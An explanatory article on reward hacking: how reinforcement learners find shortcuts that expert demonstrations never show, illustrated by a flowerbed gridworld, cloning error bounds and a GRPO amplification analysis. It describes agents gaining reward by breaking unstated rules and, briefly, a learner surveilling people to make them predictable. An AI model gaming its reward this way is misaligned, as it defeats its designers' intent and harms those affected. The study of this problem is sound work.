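# Reward hacking by shortcuts that expert demonstrations never show

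## Background: copying an expert and optimising a reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a learning system a high score while defeating the score's purpose. In some cases, the system breaks a rule that the score leaves out and that a competent person follows without thinking. Recordings of such a person at work contain no examples of the rule being broken, so a system that learns only from the recordings has none to copy. A system that learns by trial and error to raise its score can break the rule by chance, and if doing so scores well, training will reinforce it.

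Reinforcement learning and imitation learning use different feedback. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as training on positive and negative rewards. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task, and the agent learns from the discrepancy between its behaviour and the expert's. Many current systems are trained both ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes how developers train foundation models (the large networks behind chatbots) on internet data by supervised learning and then use reinforcement learning to teach them mathematics or coding.

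### The flowerbed grid

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden, a grid of 5 columns and 4 rows. It starts in the bottom left cell (S), and its goal is the bottom right cell (G). A flowerbed of 3 by 3 cells (F) fills the space between them.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  F  F  F  .
.  F  F  F  .
S  F  F  F  G
```

The *state* is the cell the robot is in, and an *action* is a step up, down, left or right. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state; it may fix one action or give each action a probability. After every action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards over one complete attempt. *Reinforcement learning* is a class of methods for improving a policy by acting and observing the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's aim as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards.

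In the garden, the robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 20 for reaching the goal. This is the *observed reward*, the score the robot is trained on. The designer also wants the robot to keep off the flowers but never wrote that down. The *true reward* includes this wish by subtracting 50 from the observed reward each time the robot steps from the path into the flower bed. The robot never receives the true reward. Four routes through the garden are worth comparing.

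| Route | Steps | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bed | 4 | 16 | −34 |
| Up one row, across the bed, down | 6 | 14 | −36 |
| Up two rows, across the bed, down | 8 | 12 | −38 |
| Round the bed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

By observed return the route round the bed comes last of the four. By true return it comes first, and by a wide margin.

Terminology varies between papers. Much of the literature calls the observed reward a "proxy", while *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports "observed return" beside "true performance" in several small grid environments, two of them from the AI Safety Gridworlds test suite.

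The rule against entering the bed is a *constraint*, a rule the designer wants the agent to follow whether or not the observed reward enforces it. A designer can write a constraint into the reward as a penalty, as the true reward does here, or state it separately. The standard way to state it separately is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a threshold that need not be zero. In the grids of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), for example, goal cells give a reward and the constraints limit how often the agent may visit certain other cells.

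*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) separates the observed reward, the true reward and the cost in a 5-by-5 grid where a robot cleans up dirt. The observed reward comes from a sensor that counts cells not showing dirt, so throwing a rug over the dirt earns the same score as picking it up. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the disposal bin. The cost goes up by one each time the robot covers dirt, and by one more if the episode ends with the robot still holding dirt. Osei points out that the observed reward gives the robot no incentive to make the longer trip to the bin.

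Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that stating constraints separately moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing a set of constraints and weights. A designer who forgot the flowerbed in the reward could just as easily forget it in the constraints.

One reason rewards tend to omit rules of this kind is the advice in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how to achieve it. The garden's observed reward is consistent with that advice. It gives a bonus for arriving and a penalty for time taken, but leaves out the rule about keeping off the flowers, which concerns how the agent gets there.

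### The cloning agent

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of the states and actions an expert produces while doing the task. The garden's expert knows about the flowers and always walks round them. Only one ten-step route does this, so a hundred demonstrations all record the same walk of three cells up, four right and three down. They contain 1,000 state–action pairs, but only 10 are distinct, out of 76 possible pairs (four actions in each of the 19 cells other than the goal). The walk covers 11 cells, including the goal, and the other 9 never appear in the demonstrations.

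*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes it as supervised learning, in which the training algorithm fits a function from the demonstrated states to the expert's actions. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), the cloned policy minimises an average loss over states the expert visited. In the garden, there are ten such states, each paired with the expert's action. A cloning agent that chooses the expert's action in all ten walks round the bed every time and collects a true return of 10.

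That training problem contains no reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as learning the mapping from states to actions without explicitly modelling the reward function. The cloning agent's ten questions and answers would be the same whether the designer set the fine for trampling flowers at 50, 5,000 or nothing.

The cloned policy stays out of the flower bed because the expert did, but the demonstrations don't show why to stay out or what to do once inside. If an error or a gust of wind puts the robot in the bed, its next action depends on how the fitted function happens to extend to cells absent from the demonstrations.

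### The reward-maximising agent

A reinforcement learning agent in the same garden instead has to find the policy with the highest observed return, which is to take the straight route, worth 16. An agent that finds this route has optimised correctly, because going round would earn 6 fewer points and any benefit of doing so isn't included in the observed reward. Whether a given algorithm finds the route depends on how it explores.

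If the observed reward includes the missing fine of 50, the return from the straight route drops to −34 and the path becomes the best route, with a return of 10. The reward maximiser should now take the path, while the cloning agent's targets stay the same.

The *occupancy measure* gives a more general form of the same point. It records how often, in discounted proportion, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

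μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ],

where γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The return, scaled by the same factor, is then a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure as the weights:

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a).

A reward at a state–action pair that a policy never reaches has weight zero, so it cannot affect that policy's return. Because the garden's walks are short, we can drop the discount and count visits. The expert visits ten state–action pairs once each and never visits the other 66. Its first nine steps give a reward of −1 each and the last gives 19, for a total of 10 under both the observed reward and the true one. The two rewards differ only at steps from the path into the bed, which the expert never takes, so more demonstrations from this expert would not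 reveal the difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by this kind of agreement, measured as a correlation over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. If the expert is the starting policy, the garden's observed reward correlates perfectly with the true one. Their definition deliberately allows the two rewards to differ by any amount at state-action pairs the starting policy never reaches.

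Some imitation methods fall between an agent that copies an expert and one that optimises a reward. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines imitation as matching the expert's occupancy measure, and one family of methods does this by letting the learner act in the environment during training. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior* notes that such a learner may meet states that are not in the demonstrations, so it needs an explicit or implicit reward function. That function has to score cells the expert never entered, so a missing rule can matter again.

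### When a shortcut counts as reward hacking

A *shortcut* here is a course of action that raises observed reward by breaking a constraint or skipping the intended task. Dharna and colleagues informally define reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They distinguish flawed rewards from environments that leave a constraint implicit, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. In the garden example, the designer could fix the problem by changing either one, adding the fine to the reward or putting up a fence.

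*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives what its authors describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. A pair of reward functions is *hackable* if the functions rank some two policies in strictly opposite order. The observed and true rewards in the garden are a hackable pair, because going straight has a higher observed return than going round (16 versus 10) but a lower true return (−34 versus 10).

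Leaving something out of a reward does not always produce a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1 point. If the observed reward counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward. If it counts only the attic, it gives the attic 1 point and the bedroom and kitchen together 0, though their true values are 1 and 2. Roughly, an omission is tolerable if everything omitted is worth less in total than any single thing included. The garden has a similar threshold. Going round takes 6 extra steps, so if the fine were below 6, the straight route would still be truly best and omitting the fine would not change the right choice.

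Hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes as a limitation that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to determine whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. The cloning agent, for example, tramples nothing, although the same hackable pair applies to it as to the reward maximiser.

Many authors use "specification gaming" as a synonym for reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. It uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training, and it studies specification gaming in deployment, where a model exploits flaws in the task it is given. Reward hacking may cause specification gaming, but evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other.

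### Unvisited, avoided and wrongly scored states

In the flowerbed grid, the same nine cells are missing from the data, off limits to the expert, and scored wrongly when the agent enters them. These are three different properties, but readers mistake one for another, and some arguments contain the same mistake.

An *unvisited* state is one that does not appear in the data, usually because it lies off any sensible route. In the experiments of *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011), the expert's paths cluster around the best ones and generally do not cover the whole state space, even though no states are prohibited. If the garden had a fifth row of plain lawn at the top, the expert would never step on it either.

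The recordings do not contain the expert's reasons, so they cannot show whether the expert avoids a state on purpose. A state the expert tries to avoid can also still appear in the demonstrations. For example, a careful but clumsy expert might slip into the bed once in a hundred walks.

Whether the reward is wrong at a state depends on the observed reward and the designer's wishes, not on who visits the state, so it can be wrong even at states the expert visits regularly. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes LapGridWorld, a track on which an agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a golden tile. The designers intend the agent to circle clockwise. The reward-maximising agent instead steps back and forth on one tile and outscores the expert, who drives over the same tiles on every lap. The demonstrations cover the state and lack only the action of turning back,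 so coverage has to refer to state–action pairs as well as states.

| Place | Expert goes there | Expert avoids it on purpose | Observed reward wrong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra row of plain lawn | No | No | No |
| Extra lawn with a faulty sensor that pays 5 per visit | No | No | Yes |
| Golden tile in LapGridWorld | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flowerbed, with a fine in the observed reward | No | Yes | No |
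| Flowerbed, with no fine | No | Yes | Yes |

Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their problem from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recorded data. An offline learner's data covers too few situations, while their agent can explore freely but has the wrong reward. More data would help the offline learner, but it would help their agent only if it contained information about the true reward.

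The shortcut that expert demonstrations never show is in the last row of the table, where all three properties hold. With the faulty sensor on the lawn, the gap in the data and the error in the reward occur in the same place by accident. With the flowerbed, both come from one rule, which the designer left out of the reward and the expert follows anyway. The demonstrations therefore lack the steps that would have exposed the omission.

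## Theory: why expert data leave states unvisited, and what a cloned policy does there

In the garden example, one rule explains every missing cell. Real recordings usually have gaps for several reasons, and the reason for a gap determines whether more recording would help.

An expert who follows the rules stays out of the flowerbed, so recording more walks won't produce examples of entering it. Skill can also keep states out of the data. A practised walker doesn't stumble, so the recordings contain no examples of stumbling or regaining balance. Experts also leave out what they don't know about or can't do. The gardener may never have noticed a gap in the hedge, or may be too heavy for a plank that would hold a small robot. Other states are rare, and a finite set of recordings misses some of them by chance.

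| Why the state is missing | More walks by the same expert | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The expert keeps a rule | No help | Someone who breaks the rule, or states it |
| The expert is too skilled to get there | Little help | Starting the expert from a bad position |
| The expert does not know the action or cannot do it | No help | A different expert, or trial and error |
| The state is rare | Helps | More walks |

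A gap can also open because the learner starts in a different state from the expert. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a very small test of this, a tree in which two left-or-right choices lead to one of four leaves. The expert starts at the root and always goes to the best leaf, which is on the right. The learner starts on the left branch and can reach only the two leaves there. No number of demonstrations would show which of those two is better, but a person comparing them could tell immediately.

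### What a finite sample can miss

Of these causes, only chance has a simple formula. If the expert visits a state in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, then N demonstrations all miss the state with probability (1 − p)^N. For a state visited in 1% of episodes, 100 demonstrations all miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It takes 299 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

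By the same formula, zero visits in 100 episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true visiting rate as high as about 3%, because (1 − p)^100 equals 0.05 when p is about 3%. The garden's expert never enters the flower bed, but the hundred walks alone cannot distinguish this expert from one who cuts through it once in forty walks.

Rare states are the most likely to be missing from the demonstrations, but a learner that follows the expert also visits them least often. If the expert visits a state with probability p, the chance that N demonstrations all miss it and the expert then visits it on a new run is p(1 − p)^N. This is largest when p is 1/(N + 1), so for 100 demonstrations a state visited with 1% probability is close to the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adds up this quantity over all |S| states. It shows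 that at each time step, the expert's probability of being in a state that the data lack at that step is, on average, at most about |S|/N.

This sum weights each state by how often the expert visits it, so a flowerbed cell, which the expert never visits, adds nothing. By this measure the hundred walks cover the garden completely, although they miss 9 of its 20 cells.

### Unseen cells and unseen actions

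The training data don't constrain what a clone does inside the flowerbed. When the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, Rajaraman and colleagues count any deterministic policy as behaviour cloning if it copies the expert wherever the data include the expert's action. If the robot's choice depends only on its cell, the four possible moves in each of the nine missing cells give 4⁹, or 262,144, such policies. All of them fit the hundred walks perfectly, but some step straight out of the bed and others circle in it for ever. A Bayesian imitator, which averages over candidate experts, also has no observations from those cells to tell the candidates apart.

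Whether the robot enters the bed in the first place depends on its actions on the path, where it does have data. Plain counting gives the straight route a probability of 0/100, or zero. That is overconfident, since a hundred walks cannot rule out a rate of 3%. A common correction adds an imaginary observation, a *pseudo-count*, to every option. With one pseudo-count each for the straight route and the route round the bed,

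P(straight) = (0 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 1/102, or about 1%.

Regularised training can produce the same number. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines cloning as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions plus a regulariser, a term that discourages extreme solutions. If q is the probability of the straight route, the demonstrations contribute −100 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0. Adding the regulariser −log q − log(1 − q) makes the total infinite at q = 0 and moves the minimum to q = 1/102.

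The 1% depends on the chosen pseudo-count and the number of recorded walks. A pseudo-count of 0.1 per route would lower it to about 0.1%, as would recording a thousand walks with a pseudo-count of one. But any positive pseudo-count gives the straight route a positive probability, so a clone that samples its route will eventually take it. An agent that starts from this clone and then trains on the observed reward initially has about a 1% chance of trying the shortcut on each attempt.

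A neural network keeps no counts. It computes a number z, called a *logit*, for each action and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Exponentials are always positive, so a softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, except through rounding. With two options, the less likely one has a probability of 1% when the gap between the logits is 4.6, and 0.1% when the gap is 6.9. Further training on the same demonstrations tends to widen the gap, so the final probability depends on the data, any regulariser and when training stops.

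The network also computes logits for cells it has never seen, because it uses the same weights for every cell. The expert steps right along the top row of the garden until it reaches the corner. A network that takes the robot's coordinates as input may well also choose right in the row below, which is planted with flowers. A robot that slipped down one cell would then continue across the flower bed.

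Such extrapolation works much better on some tasks than on others. Freire and colleagues tested cloning on small diagnostic tasks, averaging results over 15 random seeds. Cloning often came close to the best possible return, but it scored about as badly as random play on tasks with large continuous state spaces, such as steering along a randomly drawn parabola or sorting a short list of numbers by swapping them. They conjecture that cloning generalises less well to new states than methods that learn a reward, because a learned reward favours goal-directed behaviour.

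### How small errors compound

Supervised learning normally assumes that a system will meet the same kind of inputs in use as in training. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect its next inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors can then compound, and derives a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

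The derivation assumes a deterministic expert, an episode of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. As long as the clone is still on the expert's course, it picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal version of the argument:

1. The clone makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), because it must get the first t − 1 steps right and then fail.
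2. In the worst case it never recovers and loses 1 point at that step and at every later one, a total of H − t + 1.
3. The expected loss is then at most the sum over t of ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1). Dropping the factor (1 − ε)^(t−1), which is never above 1, leaves εH(H + 1)/2, which is no more than εH².

The loss also cannot exceed H, the maximum total reward in an episode. With a 1% error per step, a clone leaves a 10-step course at least once in about 9.6% of runs (1 − 0.99^10). The expected loss from step 3, before any rounding up, is 0.53 points over 10 steps, 1.97 over 20 and 37 over 100. If the clone could recover immediately after every error, the loss would be at most 0.1, 0.2 and 1 over the same lengths.

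So the quadratic growth comes from assuming that the clone never recovers, but in the garden it usually does. The expert's walk has ten decision points, each with three wrong actions. If a robot that walks into the garden's edge stays where it is, 22 of the 30 wrong actions leave it on the path, where the clone can again copy the expert's action. The other 8 put it in the flower bed. If the robot has a 1% chance of error at each step and each wrong action is equally likely, its first error takes it into the flower bed in about 2.6% of runs.

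### How many demonstrations are enough

Ross and Bagnell's argument takes the error rate ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues derive it from the number of demonstrations. A clone of a deterministic expert makes no errors in states it has seen, so all its errors come from the unseen ones, which carry a probability of at most about |S|/N. Putting this in place of ε gives an expected loss of at most about

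|S|H² / N.

The result holds up to constant factors for a finite set of states, rewards between 0 and 1, and N independent demonstrations. The policy may use a different rule at each time step. If the expert sometimes takes different actions in the same state, the bound grows by a factor of log N.

The paper also proves that every learning method has a loss about this large for some environment and some deterministic expert. In the unseen states of such an environment, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, and its mistakes there reduce its reward for the rest of the episode. A learner that knows in advance how actions change the state can plan its way back, and for this case the paper gives an algorithm with a loss of at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N.

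These are worst-case results and can be very loose. For the garden, with 20 cells, 10 steps and 100 demonstrations, the formula gives 20, twice the largest possible loss when each step earns at most 1 point. Yet one demonstration is enough to clone this expert perfectly. Rajaraman and colleagues similarly observe that a clone given one demonstration makes no errors on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic loss.

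Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found conditions under which the quadratic penalty disappears. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists their result alongside earlier ones. The result assumes that rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is between 0 and 1, and that the expert's policy is in Π, the set of policies the learner considers. For a deterministic expert, cloning then comes within δ of the expert's return after about log|Π|/δ demonstrations, where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. The formula does not include the episode's length.

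When policies are deterministic, a candidate that would depart from the expert in more than a share δ of episodes agrees with all N demonstrations with probability at most (1 − δ)^N, which is below e^(−δN). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy this bad fits all the data is at most |Π|e^(−δN), which becomes small once δ is somewhat larger than log|Π|/N. A departure loses at most the whole episode's reward, or H points on the original scale, so the loss is about H · log|Π|/N. Counting errors per episode removes the extra factor of H that Ross and Bagnell get by counting errors per step and then multiplying by the number of steps.

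The improvement requires that log|Π| not grow with H. With |A| actions, a learner that applies one rule throughout the episode chooses among |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so log|Π| = |S| log|A|. If the rule can change at every step, log|Π| is H times larger and the bound is again quadratic in H. Rajaraman and colleagues allow the rule to change, so their lower bound does not contradict the later result. A network that uses the same weights at every step is closer to the single-rule case, where the improvement holds.

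If the expert randomises, the number of demonstrations in Foster, Block and Misra's bound also depends on how much the expert's return varies, and grows with 1/δ² instead of 1/δ.

### Letting the learner act

More demonstrations do little for states the expert is too skilled to reach. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger algorithm, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), gets data there by letting the learner make its own mistakes. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the loop. In round t the agent acts according to a mixture,

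π_t = β_t · (expert) + (1 − β_t) · (learner),

where β_t is the expert's share. The expert then labels every state the agent visited with the correct action. These labels join those from all earlier rounds, and supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole collection. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

With DAgger, a garden robot that slipped into the bed during training would receive the expert's way out as a label, and the next clone would have data for that cell. The robot has to trample some flowers to get that label. The labels give only the expert's actions, and whether anyone can infer the rule from them is a separate problem. In the worst case, DAgger cannot improve on plain cloning, because Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound still applies when the learner can query the expert during N episodes.

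Other methods let the learner act but use only the original recordings as expert data. Li and colleagues compared one such method with cloning on a 9-by-9 grid where only the top right corner pays a reward. The agent starts near the opposite corner and has 20 steps. Each action works as intended with probability p, and otherwise moves the agent in one of the other three directions. Both learners received a single expert trajectory and never saw the reward. The clone copied the expert in the cells on that trajectory and moved at random elsewhere.

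The online learner built a reward table with a 1 for any state–action pair in the expert's trajectory and a 0 for the rest, then learned by trial and error in the grid to collect as much of this reward as possible. In some runs, Li and colleagues made the table coarser by giving all the cells in a block the same value. At p = 0.65, the online learner did about as well as the clone with the finest table, but much better with coarser ones, coming close to the optimum. When they varied p from 0.45 to 0.75 with the coarsest table, it outperformed the clone at every value. These results are averages over five random seeds.

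Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller set of rewards the learner has to choose from. A coarse table also extends the reward to cells near the expert's route, so an agent pushed off the route by noise still has something to aim for. This grid has no forbidden cells, so the experiment tests whether the agent can recover but not whether it follows rules. In the garden, a block containing both path and flowers would give both the same reward.

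The same paper includes harder tests on simulated robots, with 64 expert trajectories for each task. On the humanoid, the most complex of the three bodies, cloning scored 343, the paper's online method 5,816 and the expert 5,885. The difference was smaller on the one-legged hopper, where cloning scored 2,857, the online method 3,451 and the expert 3,609.

### When the driver sees more than the car

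So far the learner and the expert have perceived the same states. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where they do not, a mismatch known as the *imitation gap*. In its example, a car learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog. The car should slow down, but the expert could see far ahead and never needed to. Neither more recordings in clear weather nor a perfect copy of the expert would help.

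The first demonstration of the problem uses a 13-by-13 maze. The expert always sees the goal and walks directly to it, so the recordings contain no searching. The cloned policy sees the goal only from nearby. Over ten random seeds, it fell well short of the return that reinforcement learning achieved with the same restricted view. A clone of an expert whose view was equally restricted matched that return.

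The main experiment used recorded human driving in a simulator, with about 153,000 scenarios for training and 44,000 for testing. One car detected everything in the recordings, two detected only what was within 4 or 6 metres, and one had an error in its own position with a standard deviation of 3 metres. Grislain and colleagues trained each car once by cloning alone and once by cloning plus reinforcement learning, with a small weight on the reinforcement learning. The only rewards were −1 for each time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle and −1 for each step off the road. The figures below are the percentages of test scenarios in which each failure happened at least once.

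| What the car perceives | Off road, cloning | Off road, with penalty | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 8.18 | 6.87 | 22.20 | 21.18 |
| Everything, with position error | 8.95 | 7.20 | 22.39 | 20.91 |
| Within 6 metres | 6.03 | 5.01 | 23.61 | 22.97 |
| Within 4 metres | 7.31 | 4.16 | 24.42 | 24.45 |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that the penalty effectively mitigates the failures. That seems fair for road departures, which became less common for every car and fell by over 40% for the car with the narrowest view. That car also ended up further from the human's trajectory than its clone did, so it had learned something the recordings did not contain. The researchers observed it braking hard when road lines came into view. The collision rate improved much less, falling by at most 1.5 percentage points, and not at all for the car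 with the narrowest view.

It's also not clear how much of the benefit comes from closing the imitation gap. The car that perceives everything improved too, and its off-road rate fell by more than that of the car with a 6-metre view. The paper notes that even this car lacks some of what a human driver perceives, such as the sound of a horn. That gap may explain the improvement, but the penalty might also help with ordinary cloning errors. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

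The penalty alone is a poor description of driving, because a car that never moved would incur few penalties. The recordings supply the rest. In the garden, by contrast, the reward leaves out the prohibition.

### Is imitation the safer method?

The case for imitation is that a cloned policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, with no reward that a shortcut could increase. The nearest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting, in which the policy reproduces accidental details of the recordings.

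Ross and Bagnell's bound supports a version of this argument. The bound holds for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, even one that nobody has written down. So a clone that rarely departs from an expert who follows the rules cannot earn much less true return than that expert, whatever the observed reward leaves out. An agent that maximises the observed reward has no such guarantee.

How much protection this gives depends on how much reward an error can lose. In the garden, the true reward for a single step ranges from −51 for entering the bed to 19 for reaching the goal. For a 1% error rate, scaling the bound to that range of 70 raises it from 0.53 points to 37, while the expert's whole return is 10. The real loss would be far smaller because the robot usually recovers, but a designer could not tell that from the bound.

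A clone can also do harm without any incentive. The clones in IGDrivSim left the road in 6% to 9% of scenarios and collided in 22% to 24%, though their training rewarded neither. If the expert breaks rules in the recordings, the clone will learn to break them too. It is reasonable to call imitation "safer" if the worry is a learner that exploits flaws in its score, but the claim is much weaker if the worry is accidents. In the driving results, a small penalty made the clones safer, at least at staying on the road.

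The argument also depends on the recordings being fixed. Suppose instead that a learner acts in the world and receives a reward whenever its action matches the one a person would choose in the same situation. It could then earn more reward by making people easier to predict, for instance by installing cameras to watch them. This strategy would be hard to find by trial and error, but the learner would be rewarded for it. A clone trained on old recordings would gain nothing from it, because new cameras cannot change what the expert did in those recordings.

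## Theory: how reward optimisation finds and amplifies a shortcut

A clone trained on the hundred walks may still go straight through the flowerbed about once in a hundred attempts. Suppose the designer trains it further by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. The straight route scores 16 and the route round the bed scores 10, so the clone's rare departure from the expert receives the higher reward.

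In each round of training, the robot makes a batch of complete attempts, or *rollouts*. In one round, a rollout happens to cross the flowers and scores higher than the rest. The algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable, so later batches contain more crossings.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes how GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, scores rollouts. GRPO takes a group of rollouts of the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 1 robot in 16 goes straight and 15 go round, the mean is 10.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.45. The straight rollout scores about 3.9 and each of the others scores about −0.26. If all 16 go round, every score is zero and the robot learns nothing about the bed.

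Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels out the size of the gain. A shortcut that saved 0.06 points instead of 6 would get the same 3.9, so this algorithm can reinforce a tiny loophole as strongly as a large one.

### How long amplification takes

We can simplify the garden example by having the robot make a single choice, going straight with probability p and round with probability 1 − p. Its expected observed return is then 16p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 6p, and its expected true return is 10 − 44p. Every increase in p therefore raises the expected observed return and lowers the expected true return.

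A softmax policy stores this choice as log-odds, θ = log(p / (1 − p)), the gap between the two logits. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient of the expected observed return with respect to θ is therefore

6p(1 − p).

At each update, gradient ascent multiplies this gradient by the learning rate and adds the result to θ. The gradient contains the factor p because the robot gets evidence about the straight route only by taking it. The gradient is 1.5 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.06 at p = 0.01.

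With small updates, the time needed to go from a starting probability p₀ to 0.5 is

t = (1/6) · [ 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀) ],

measured in units of one over the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, one unit is ten updates. The table also gives the chance that a batch of G rollouts contains at least one shortcut, which is 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 0.5 | At least one shortcut in 16 rollouts | At least one in 64 |
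|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 18 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 169 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0 | Never | 0% | 0% |

When p₀ is small, the term 1/p₀ dominates, so a shortcut that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as long to take over. Little visibly changes for most of that time. A robot that starts out taking the shortcut 1% of the time needs almost 9 units to reach 2% and about 16 to reach 10%, but then only 4.4 more to reach 90%. The observed return rises from 10.06 to 10.6 over the first 16 units and to 15.4 over the next 4.4, while the true return falls from 9.56 to 5.6 and then to −29.6.

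These times depend on the update rule. The natural gradient, which rescales each update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, would raise θ at a constant rate of 6 and reach p = 0.5 in about 0.8 units from 1% and 1.2 units from 0.1%, so initial rarity would matter much less. The calculation also treats training as a smooth average, but real training samples a finite number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts per batch and p = 0.001, the robot would take 63 batches on average to make its first crossing. This suggests that more rollouts per task can make hacking dominate earlier, as Deng and colleagues found. They also found that the starting rate alone does not determine when hacking dominates.

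A shortcut can have a starting probability of zero even though a softmax gives every action some chance, because many systems don't sample from the full softmax. In *SimHack*'s training runs, the sampler kept only the most probable options that together made up 95% of the probability. If the garden robot chose its route in a single draw under this rule, it would never take a shortcut that had a 1% probability. A language model makes a separate draw for each word or part of a word, so it may still reach a shortcut through some other wording.

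### Routes into a policy that never takes the shortcut

A policy that never chooses to go straight can still enter the bed if the algorithm sometimes replaces its choice with a random action. The agent in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) acted randomly in this way 1% of the time. With four actions to choose from, a garden robot with the same setting would randomly step from its starting cell into the bed in 0.25% of attempts. The probability of four such steps in a row, enough to cross the bed, is about 4 in 100 billion.

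The odds are far higher if the network has learned to step right along the top row and also does so inside the bed. The robot then needs only one random step, and it completes the straight route in about 0.24% of attempts. The chance of finding the shortcut therefore depends heavily on what the clone does in cells it has never seen.

Another way in is through errors in the agent's estimates. Some algorithms learn a *value* Q(s, a) for each action, an estimate of the future reward after taking action a in state s. A method called Q-learning updates each estimate towards

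r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions available there. The recordings contain evidence for the expert's action in s′ but none for the others. The network still outputs values for those actions, and the maximum selects whichever is highest.

With γ = 1, the rest of the expert's route from the cell just above the robot's start earns 11 points. If the network happens to output 30 for stepping right from that cell, into the bed, the estimate for the robot's first step moves towards −1 + 30 = 29, although following the expert would earn 10. Further updates can spread the error to other cells, even though no robot has ever tried the step into the bed.

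Hester and colleagues identified this problem in agents that learn from demonstrations before acting for themselves. They added a penalty that pushes the value of every other action in a recorded state at least 0.8 below the value of the expert's action. When they removed the penalty on two Atari games, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

In the garden, the penalty would cover the 30 untaken actions in the ten cells where the expert chose an action. It would not directly affect the 36 actions inside the bed. It also applies only to recorded data, so the robot's own experience can still overturn the expert's preference. If the false value of 30 leads the robot into the bed, experience will lower the estimate only to 15, the actual return from that cell by the route through the flowers. This is still higher than the 11 for the path. A mistaken estimate can therefore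 lead the robot to the shortcut, and the robot will then keep using it because it does earn more reward.

Atari's Road Runner may be an example of reward overriding demonstrations. Hester and colleagues note that agents typically learn to exploit the score in a way that differs greatly from human play. Their human player scored at most 20,200. The agent that started from recordings of this player did better than an agent without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps and matched it afterwards, which suggests that it ended up using the exploit too. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted, since a high score is arguably the point of the game.

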